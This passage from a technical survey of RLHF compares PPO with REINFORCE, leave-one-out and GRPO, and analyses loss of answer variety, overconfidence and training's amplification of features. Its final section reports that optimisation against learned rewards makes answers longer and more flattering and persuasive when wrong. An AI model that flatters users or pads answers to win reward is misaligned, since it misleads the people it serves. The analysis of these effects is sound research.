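Displacement also cannot explain Swamy and colleagues' finding that reward models predict held-out preferences better than DPO policies do. That test uses only the difference between two answers' log probability ratios, which stays the same when both ratios fall by the same amount. Displacement could still cause part of online training's lead in the quality of generated answers. Researchers could measure that part by filtering the offline data until preferred answers stop losing probability, then checking how much of the lead remains.

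## Why do simple policy-gradient methods match PPO?

With a learned reward model and short answers, developers can remove most of what distinguishes PPO from the simplest policy-gradient method and get equal or better results. This is probably because each update changes the policy very little and the average reward of several answers to a prompt can replace PPO's learned value function. On long reasoning problems, a carefully trained value function can still help.

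### What PPO adds to REINFORCE

REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, samples an answer $y$ and moves the policy's parameters in the direction

$$(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

Here $R$ is the reward minus the KL penalty, and $b$ is a *baseline*. The update makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. Any baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer leaves the average gradient unchanged, because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over answers sampled from $\pi$.

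Subtracting a good baseline from the reward reduces noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose two answers are equally likely, their rewards are 11 and 10, and the policy has one adjustable logit. The true gradient is 0.25. Without a baseline, a single sample gives an estimate of either 5.5 or −5. With a baseline of 10.5, either sample gives exactly 0.25.

PPO treats each token as a separate action. It trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the final reward from each partial answer, so the baseline changes as the answer unfolds. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) converts these predictions into an *advantage* for each token, an estimate of how much better that token was than the policy's average choice. If $V(s_t)$ is the prediction before token $t$ and $r_t$ is any reward received at that token, then

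$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The table shows a three-token answer with a final reward of 1, ignoring the KL penalty.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction before the token | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Change, δ | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.6 |
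| Advantage, λ = 0 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

With λ = 1, the later predictions cancel, and each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before that token. Errors in the critic then add noise but no bias. With λ = 0, training makes the second token less likely because the critic's prediction fell after it, even if the critic was wrong. Lowering λ reduces noise but makes training depend more on the critic's accuracy.

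PPO also limits how far each batch of answers can move the policy. It usually makes several updates per batch, so after the first update the answers come from a slightly older policy. Write $w_t$ for the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated it. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(w_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

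With ε = 0.2, a common setting, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the policy gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. At the first update every probability ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the gradient is the plain policy gradient with PPO's advantages.

These additions help in general reinforcement learning. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated movement tasks, such as making a humanoid walk. Plain policy gradient did worse than PPO on all five, probably because it cannot handle data from older versions of the policy. GAE with λ = 0.9 worked well on every task. But those agents started from random networks, whereas RLHF starts from a model that already writes fluent answers.

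### Removing the parts

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested PPO's components on language models. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts, and trained both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's data set of helpful and harmless dialogue. In each setting, all the online methods used the same reward model.

Lowering λ from 1 towards 0 steadily reduced the reward the Llama model reached. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it helped slightly, if anything. Setting λ to 1 and removing both clipping and the probability ratio leaves "vanilla policy gradient", which still uses a critic as its baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues then replaced the critic with a running average of past rewards and treated the whole answer as one action, which gives REINFORCE. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to those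 in the data sets.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Leave-one-out, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| Leave-one-out, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Vanilla policy gradient beat PPO by 3 to 20 percentage points, and dropping the critic added at most 3 more. REINFORCE still did worse than DPO on dialogue. Of the methods in the table, only leave-one-out, which uses several answers per prompt, beat DPO in all three settings.

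The PPO runs may have been poorly tuned. On dialogue, the Llama model trained with PPO gave answers averaging 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for leave-one-out with four answers. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) also used PPO to train a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, and its best model beat the human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the 67.6% in the table because GPT-3.5 was the judge, but it suggests that careful tuning can close much of the gap. The results are good evidence that PPO's extra parts are unnecessary in this setting, but weaker evidence that they do harm.

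### Using other answers as the baseline

The leave-one-out method samples $k$ answers to a prompt and gives each answer a baseline equal to the average reward of the other $k-1$. That average does not depend on the answer itself, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased. GRPO instead subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

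Suppose four answers have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The GRPO column uses their standard deviation, 1.87. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) defines this with the number of answers as the divisor in the variance.

| Reward | Average of the other three | Leave-one-out advantage | Dr. GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 | −2 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | −1 | −0.53 |
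| 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3 | 1.60 |

Each leave-one-out advantage is exactly 4/3 of the Dr. GRPO one. For $k$ answers the factor is always $k/(k-1)$, so the two methods differ only in step size. GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters more because it changes how much each prompt counts. If all four rewards were ten times as large, the leave-one-out advantages would also be ten times as large, but GRPO's would not change.

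These baselines need no critic, so training requires one fewer large network in memory. But the policy has to generate several answers to every prompt, which takes a lot of compute when answers are long. The extra answers may also account for part of leave-one-out's lead over REINFORCE in Ahmadian and colleagues' results.

### A strong starting point

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF has little need for PPO's noise reduction because a pretrained and fine-tuned model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. A simple calculation supports this. If each token has its own logit, the average squared length of $\nabla\log\pi$ for one token choice is

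$$1 - \sum_i \pi_i^2.$$

This is almost 1 for a uniform choice among 50,000 tokens and about 0.1 when one token has a probability of 95%. Concentration therefore reduces this source of noise about tenfold per token. But the noise adds up over an answer. If every context has its own logits, 500 tokens at 95% contribute about as much noise as 50 uniformly random ones, so the argument is weaker for long answers.

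Ahmadian and colleagues did not vary the starting point to test the explanation. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) ran PPO without supervised fine-tuning first, and the model lost much of its language ability during training. So PPO needs a good starting point too, but this result does not show whether a good start makes the critic unnecessary. Comparing REINFORCE with PPO from checkpoints taken at different stages of pretraining would test that.

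PPO's critic may also be too inaccurate to help. *GRPO-λ* (2025) notes that a critic is useful only if it is reasonably accurate, which is hard to achieve when training language models. Ahmadian and colleagues' λ experiment fits both this explanation and their own, because lowering λ reduces noise but also gives the critic's errors more influence.

### One reward at the end

Reward models score only finished answers, so one can treat the whole answer as a single action. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) explain in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* why this is equivalent to treating each token as an action when later rewards are not discounted. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the KL divergence likewise splits into a sum over tokens. REINFORCE therefore gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

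This equivalence shows that the one-step view optimises the right objective, but not that it does so efficiently. For example, suppose the first token decides whether the reward is 1 or 0, with equal probability, and the next 100 tokens do not affect it. REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.5 gives each later token an advantage of either 0.5 or −0.5. These average to zero over many answers, but they add noise to every update. An accurate critic would predict the reward exactly after the first token, so the later advantages would all be zero.

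When the only reward comes at the end, an accurate critic in principle becomes more useful as answers get longer, so a single final reward is not a reason to avoid a critic. The answers in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments were short, so a critic could have helped only a little. That may be why replacing it with a running average did no harm.

### Small updates

The most direct evidence for any of these explanations is that clipping rarely takes effect. If the policy barely changes between generating a batch and finishing its updates on it, the data stay nearly on-policy and clipping has little to correct. Zheng and colleagues also found PPO fairly tolerant of computing the probability ratios against the original reference model instead of the recent policy. Training only fluctuated in its later stages.

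Whether the data stay on-policy depends on settings such as the learning rate and the number of updates per batch. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, using verifiable rewards and four updates per batch. With PPO's clipping, the training reward rose and then collapsed. The reward stayed stable with a rule that limits the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

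The two rules treat rare tokens differently. With ε = 0.2, PPO's rule stops pushing up a token with a probability of 0.001 once it reaches 0.0012, but lets one with a probability of 0.5 rise to 0.6. Qi and colleagues did not report a run without any clipping, so their result does not directly contradict Ahmadian and colleagues' result, but it shows that how an algorithm limits its updates can matter in long runs.

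### Normalisation

Early work on RLHF suggested that stability depended on details such as normalising the rewards or advantages. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments with a seven-billion-parameter Chinese model, scaling the rewards by their standard deviation made no clear difference. Normalising and clipping the rewards steadied training, as did strict limits on the advantages, but only a KL or entropy penalty kept it stable for long. (An entropy penalty, usually called an entropy bonus, rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied.)

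Huang and colleagues found no benefit from dividing rewards by their standard deviation. Doing so led to shorter summaries that won less often when GPT-3.5 was the judge, although this may partly reflect a bias towards longer summaries. They also normalised the advantages but did not test whether this helped.

In recent experiments with verifiable rewards, Qi and colleagues found that removing advantage normalisation left training reward about the same and improved results on AIME 2025, which was outside the training data. They argue that advantages should shrink as a policy approaches its best performance, so that the updates shrink towards zero too. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the remaining advantages, including their noise. Subtracting the batch mean can also make small positive advantages negative. For example, advantages of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 become −0.3, −0.1 and 0.4,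 so the update makes two better-than-average choices less likely.

### When a critic still helps

The newest evidence for critics comes mostly from tasks with long answers and verifiable rewards. On 40,300 mathematics problems, with answers of up to 24,000 tokens, Qi and colleagues' critic-based method did better than Dr. GRPO, which used 16 answers per prompt. Both methods used the same total number of answers, so the critic-based method could cover 16 times as many prompts per batch. On two larger models with 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat Dr. GRPO.

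The critic's design matters a great deal. Qi and colleagues' method did better than an otherwise identical one that normalised advantages and let the critic predict rewards outside the possible range. They also trained the critic on the actual final rewards instead of the usual targets, which partly contain the critic's own earlier predictions. With the usual targets, the critic seemed to predict almost perfectly because it was largely matching its own predictions, but the policy's training was unstable.

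Long answers also require a different λ. With λ = 0.99, the final reward has a weight of only about 0.004% in the advantage of a token 1,000 places earlier, so that advantage depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions. Qi and colleagues instead set $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.4L)$ for an answer of $L$ tokens, which keeps the final reward's weight in the first token's advantage at about 8% for any length.

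Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) find in *EasyPPO* that the critic is a major source of PPO's instability. They trained strictly on-policy, so answers from older policies cannot have caused this instability. One cause was the common practice of discarding answers that reach the length limit. If the developer discards them for both the critic and the policy, training maximises the average reward of finished answers only. Suppose a policy finishes half its answers, with an average reward of 0.6, and unfinished answers earn nothing. If it then finishes only 10%, with an average of 0.7, this objective improves even though the overall average falls from 0.30 to 0.07. In their coding runs, the share of unfinished answers approached 100%. Keeping unfinished answers in the critic's training data largely prevented this.

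Another cause was that prompts with highly variable rewards dominated the critic's updates. The expected squared gradient for a prompt is proportional to

$$(\text{prediction error})^2 + \text{variance of the reward}.$$

If the critic's estimate of the average reward is off by 0.1 on two prompts whose rewards have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, its expected squared error is about 50 times as large on the second prompt. Zhou and colleagues divide each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. Dividing the policy's advantages this way changes what the policy optimizes, but dividing the critic's loss does not change what an ideal critic would learn, since the best prediction for each prompt is still its average reward.

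Together with smaller critic batches, these changes raised the best validation score over ordinary PPO by 15% on coding, 2% on mathematics and 9% on multi-step search. Each figure comes from one run per method. The results show how to improve PPO, but they don't establish whether it beats leave-one-out or GRPO, because the main comparisons were with other critic-based methods.

Assigning credit to smaller parts of an answer can also help with a learned reward model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, trained Gemma-2-9B with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. They estimated each sentence's contribution by replacing it with alternatives and measuring how the score changed, then divided each sentence's share among its tokens. GPT-4o-mini preferred the resulting model in about 53% of comparisons and a model trained with ordinary PPO in 36.5%. Skipping the sentence step and dividing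 credit directly among tokens made training more prone to early instability under aggressive settings. A single score for a whole answer contains little information about individual tokens, so very fine divisions may mostly reflect noise.

### Why convergence theorems do not settle the matter

The usual convergence guarantee for stochastic gradient methods requires a smooth objective, unbiased gradient estimates with limited noise, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. Leave-one-out REINFORCE nearly meets these conditions if it makes one update per fresh batch, although real runs use adaptive optimisers and stop after relatively few steps.

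PPO departs further from the conditions. Clipping removes part of the gradient, any λ below 1 adds the critic's errors to the gradient, and the critic has to track a changing policy. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also biases the gradient estimate, because each answer's own reward affects the divisor. Brown and colleagues describe PPO's motivation as heuristic. They prove that their token-level method makes the same updates as a modified PPO that replaces clipping with a KL penalty towards the previous policy. This equivalence may help explain why algorithms that look different perform similarly, but it does not prove that ordinary PPO converges.

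Even where the standard guarantee applies, it shows only that the gradient approaches zero. Without a KL penalty, the gradient is also zero for a policy that always gives the worst answer, because that policy never samples anything better. A theorem that explained RLHF's success would therefore need an assumption about how often the starting model gives good answers.

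## Why do a model's answers become less varied?

RLHF makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike and tends to make the model overconfident. Much of this follows from the objective, because with the weak KL penalties that developers use, the optimal policy turns a slight majority preference among raters into near certainty. But good answers also disappear even when they earn exactly the same reward as the ones that remain. The optimal policy cannot explain this loss, but the way training changes the policy probably can.

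### Better on new inputs, less varied

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared three ways of summarising Reddit posts with LLaMA 7B: a supervised model, best-of-16 sampling from that model, and a policy trained with PPO and β = 0.05. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. Best-of-16 won most often and the supervised model least often, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were not in the training data. Among models trained to follow instructions, PPO did best. It did much better than supervised fine-tuning on instructions with several linked steps, which were harder and outside the training data.

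To measure variety, the researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They counted distinct word sequences, measured how far apart the summaries' sentence embeddings were, and used a language-inference model to check how often summaries contradicted or implied one another. The PPO policy's summaries were much less varied in wording and meaning than the supervised model's, but scored about the same on contradiction.

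The gap was much smaller when Kirk and colleagues took one summary from each post. In that comparison, best-of-16 was at least as varied as the supervised model in wording and meaning, although it used the same reward model as PPO. So the reward model alone does not explain the loss of variety. But best-of-16 also optimises only weakly, since its KL divergence from the model it samples is at most 1.84 nats. They also saw no meaningful differences in early tests on the instruction-following models, perhaps because their measures suit short texts better than long ones.

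O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured variety after each stage of training. Supervised and reward-based fine-tuning had different effects on the spread of next-token predictions and on the variety of whole answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), supervised fine-tuning could raise or lower a model's variety to bring it closer to that of the target data.

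### Losing the other side of a disagreement

One-sided training data can make a model's answers less varied under any of the usual training methods. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers at opposite ends of a value scale such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models towards one end of each scale, using supervised fine-tuning on three models, RLHF on Llama-3.1 and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini.

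Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions, as intended. They also became harder to steer. At the start, they followed prompts well when told to answer according to the opposite value, but they increasingly gave the trained answer anyway. Both effects extended to topics left out of training. In RLHF and DPO, weaker regularisation made the loss of steerability worse.

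In most of the failures, the model could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested value. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the steerability while mostly preserving the new default. The closed-form optimum treats each prompt separately, so it does not imply that training on neutral questions would change how the model answers requests for the opposite view. That effect must come from how the network generalises. The training was deliberately one-sided, so the amount of steerability lost is weak evidence about deployed models.

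### How a small majority becomes near certainty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the loss of variety from the objective itself. As described earlier, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of one answer over another by the raters' odds to the power 1/β. If a prompt has only two possible answers and a share $p$ of raters prefers $y$, then

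$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta},$$

with $1-p$ in place of $p$ for the other answer. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the majority's answer if the reference model gives each answer half the time.

| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
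| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. These values are comparable only if the rewards stay on the Bradley-Terry scale, because halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β.

If raters are evenly split, the formula leaves the reference model's proportions unchanged, but a learned reward model rarely produces exact ties. Suppose a prompt has a million equally good and equally likely answers, and the reward model's errors on them are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance that two sampled answers are identical then rises by a factor of $e^{(0.1/\beta)^2}$, which is 2.7 for β = 0.1 and 55 for β = 0.05. Small errors can therefore concentrate the policy on a smaller share of the good answers.

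In the same closed form, a KL penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues from this that the penalty prevents collapse. But in the 80% example with β = 0.1, the minority's answer keeps a probability of about one in a million.

### Overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but much less so after post-training. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes worse calibration as a risk for RLHF models in general.

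The two-answer formula suggests a reason. If the reward model's scores correspond to only a 60% preference for the correct answer, the policy still gives that answer 98% of the time when β = 0.1. Its confidence then depends more on the weight of the KL penalty than on the strength of the evidence.

Slocum and colleagues note that raising the sampling temperature corrects this well on multiple-choice questions. That fits the formula, because a higher temperature divides all the logits by a constant, which undoes a power. In the example, a temperature of 10 would bring 98% back to 60%. The correction is exact only when the reference model has no preference between the answers.

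### How many good answers survive

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to any number of answers and any reward. At the optimum, an answer has at least a tenth of the most likely answer's probability only if its value of $r + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is within 2.3β of the highest. With β = 0.05, answers that are equally likely under the reference model must have rewards within about 0.12 of each other to meet this condition. With β = 0.001, described there as a common value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one such answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

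If two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model for every β. Weakening the penalty therefore never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward.

When the better answer is the rarer one, the penalty strength β determines which of the two dominates. In one of their examples, the rewards are 0.75 and 1, and the reference model's log-probabilities are −4.05 and −5.95. The two answers become equally likely when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The better answer gets 20% of their combined probability when β is 0.5 and 96% when β is 0.05. A strong penalty would keep both answers, but it would also keep many bad ones.

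### Why reversing the KL does not solve the problem

A common intuition is that the standard KL picks out one mode of a distribution and the forward KL covers all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this holds when one fits a restricted distribution, such as a single bell curve, to a complicated one. A flexible model can match the whole target under either divergence, so the shape of the target matters more. Using the forward KL as the penalty changes the target to

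$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where the constant Λ, which is larger than the highest reward, makes the probabilities sum to one. Equally rewarded answers again keep the reference model's ratio.

Under the forward penalty, unequal rewards still concentrate probability on the better answer, though less abruptly. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0.9. With β = 0.01, the better answer gets 99.995% of the probability under the standard penalty and 95% under the forward one. With β = 0.001, its share under the forward penalty rises to 99.5%.

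Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) disagree, arguing in *The Choice of Divergence* that the right divergence can preserve diversity in training with verifiable rewards. An independent comparison gives their method little support on one measure, how often at least one of eight attempts is correct. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on mathematics. Across six tests, the method from *The Choice of Divergence* averaged 45.1% on this measure, and ordinary GRPO averaged 45.4%.

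### Raters' taste for familiar text

In their 2025 work on the Verbalized Sampling method, Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the raters. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found that raters tend to favour answers to which base models assign higher probability, even when the answers are matched for correctness. A perfectly estimated reward would include this *typicality bias*, so collecting more comparisons would not remove it.

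The closed form shows what such a bias could do. Suppose raters' rewards equal an answer's quality $q$ plus $a\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, where $a$ measures how much they like familiar text. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+a/\beta}\,e^{q(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose three equally good answers have reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With $a = \beta = 0.1$, the exponent on the reference model is 2, and the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%. If $a$ rises to 0.5 while $\beta$ stays at 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the most familiar answer gets 98.5%. With $\beta = 1$ and $a = 0.1$, the exponent is only 1.1. Typicality bias therefore complements the explanation from the objective, because raters introduce a small difference in reward and a weak KL penalty magnifies it.

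### Why equally rewarded answers disappear

With verifiable rewards, there are no raters and every correct answer earns the same reward. The optimal policy then keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers, but trained models often don't. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. Across a range of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most of those, but not all, settled on 1, which the starting model preferred. The optimal policy would still prefer 1, so any run that settled on 2 had not reached the optimum. This undermines the claim in the 2026 version of their paper that the objective causes collapse regardless of the algorithm.

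Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, identify a feedback loop in the policy gradient, which is small for rare answers. If each answer has its own logit and two answers have the same advantage $A$ (reward minus the policy's average reward), then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (\pi_1-\pi_2)\,A.$$

While the advantage is positive, the more common answer's lead grows. Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 6% and 4%, and one wrong answer has the other 90%. Exact gradient steps with no KL penalty give the following results.

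| Total probability of the correct answers | Less common answer's share of that total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 8% |

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but they derive this equation without a KL term. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards the reference model's, and would restore the share to 40% if training ran long enough. The feedback also weakens as wrong answers become rare, because the advantage shrinks. The idealised PPO steps described earlier, which multiply each probability by $e^{r/b}$, would leave the ratio unchanged, so this kind of collapse depends on how the optimiser moves the policy.

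Sampling noise can make the probabilities of answers diverge even when they start out equally likely. Li, Galhotra and Cardie simulated 300 possible answers, with two groups of 20 correct ones that had the same starting probability. The groups stayed equally likely with exact gradients but drifted apart when each update used 8, 16 or 32 sampled answers. Smaller samples generally made the drift worse.

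In 92.4% of 900 simulations, some with groups of unequal size, one group became so rare within 1,000 steps that an update would include less than one answer from it on average. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered in the next 200 steps. An answer that is never sampled cannot receive a reward, and if a kind of answer has a probability of 2%, about 85% of batches of eight contain no answers of that kind.

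### What remedies say about the cause

Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts, an entropy bonus with weight α and a penalty with weight β for answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The optimal policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r/\alpha}$. Suppose 60% of people prefer one of two answers, the reference model gives both equal probability, and β = 0.1. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the majority answer's probability from 98% to 88%, and raising it to 1 lowers the probability to 60%.

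Mistral-7B wrote more varied stories when trained with a DPO version of this objective than with ordinary DPO. The stories were also more fluent than those from ordinary DPO at a high sampling temperature, which contained many non-words. Intermediate values of α worked best, perhaps because some disagreement between raters is noise that a model should not reproduce. But this method would flatten a peaked distribution whatever had caused the peak, so its success doesn't identify the cause.

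MARA, a remedy from GX-Chen and colleagues, tests the objective more directly. It finds the answers in a batch whose reward exceeds a threshold, then adjusts their rewards so that those answers are all equally likely at the optimum. In the task with 1 and 2, many runs learned to give both numbers about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts with a learned reward model.

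| Method | Reward from a second model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, standard KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so only the forward version stands out in that column. All four methods, including MARA, made the answers less varied in meaning. Either the sharpness of the objective was not the main cause of that loss, or the threshold left out too many good answers. Wording became more varied under every method but less varied in Kirk and colleagues' summaries, so the direction of the effect also depends on the task or the measure.

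Another remedy gives rare answers more weight in training. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the batch. On a small grid with four equally good peaks, GRPO put most of its probability on one peak despite an entropy bonus, while the corrected version covered all four. Free-form answers rarely repeat word for word, so applying this method to chat would require grouping answers by meaning.

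Li, Galhotra and Cardie store varied correct solutions from the starting model and train on them again when the model becomes less likely to produce them. For the smallest model, this raised the share of problems solved in eight attempts from 45.4% with GRPO to 46.9%, with almost the same accuracy on a single attempt. Simply adding supervised training on the same solutions to reinforcement learning gave 45.3%. The gain is small, but it suggests that ordinary training had suppressed some useful solutions.

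Verbalized Sampling requires no training. A user asks the model for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, then samples from that list (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). This can work only if the trained model can still produce the alternatives. Stating the probabilities may add little. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers to simple questions when asked for up to 100 answers at once, and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

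### Measuring each cause separately

One of Kirk and colleagues' results fits none of these explanations well. They varied β from 0.01 to 1 and found that stronger penalties made the summaries of a given post less varied and generally worse. As the penalty grows, the optimal policy should approach the supervised model, which was more varied. The runs evidently did not reach the optimum, but that does not explain why a stronger penalty reduced variety. Dierking and colleagues found that weaker regularisation did more harm. They computed their RLHF gradients exactly over the available answers, so sampling noise may account for the difference.

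A direct test would be to draw many samples from the reference model on a task with short answers and weight each one by $e^{r/\beta}$. The variety of the reweighted samples estimates how varied the answers would be under the objective alone, and any further loss of variety in the trained policy must come from training. Repeating the calculation with a reward model fitted only to pairs whose two answers are equally likely under the reference model would estimate how much the raters' preference for familiar text contributes.

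## Why does training amplify length, flattery and other side features?

Optimisation makes a feature more common if high-scoring answers have it more often than other answers do, whether or not anyone wanted it. In some experiments, RLHF has made answers longer, more flattering and more convincing when wrong. A short calculation shows whether a feature will become more or less common, but only after someone has measured how the learned reward varies with that feature. Nobody can yet predict from the preference data alone which features a run will amplify. These features also don't always come from preference training.

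### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in PPO came from longer answers. They trained LLaMA-7B on three data sets: WebGPT, where people compared answers to general questions; Stack, where upvotes ranked answers to technical questions; and RLCD, which has synthetic preferences between dialogue answers. They then sorted the answers into groups spanning 20 tokens of length and compared rewards before and after training within each group.

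| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model: ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate: PPO with a reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate: longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

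The 2% figure for WebGPT is rough because few of the trained model's answers were short enough to compare with the starting model's. With a stronger KL penalty, the two models' answer lengths overlapped more, and 15% of the gain remained.

Rewarding length alone worked about as well as the learned reward model on all three data sets. The language models that judged the answers may favour long ones, but this cannot fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers gave longer answers on average than training for length did, yet they won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by describing more.

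They also tried to limit length during PPO by strengthening the KL penalty, penalizing length directly, rescaling rewards and removing long answers from training. Rescaling worked well on WebGPT, where it cut the average length from 230 to 128 tokens and left the policy about level with ordinary PPO (a 49% win rate against it). On RLCD, the same change reduced the win rate to 41%. Some runs with length limits failed to raise the reward, and the successful ones still produced models that gave longer answers than the starting model.

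Later evaluations often correct for answer length, and large gains remain. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, for example, online DPO nearly tripled the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate. Unless the correction misses much of the effect of length, recent preference training does much more than lengthen answers.

### How optimisation spreads a feature

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the effect from the closed-form optimum, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ up to a constant. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer has some feature and 0 otherwise. Differentiating the optimal policy's average of $g$ with respect to 1/β gives

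$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(g,\,r).$$

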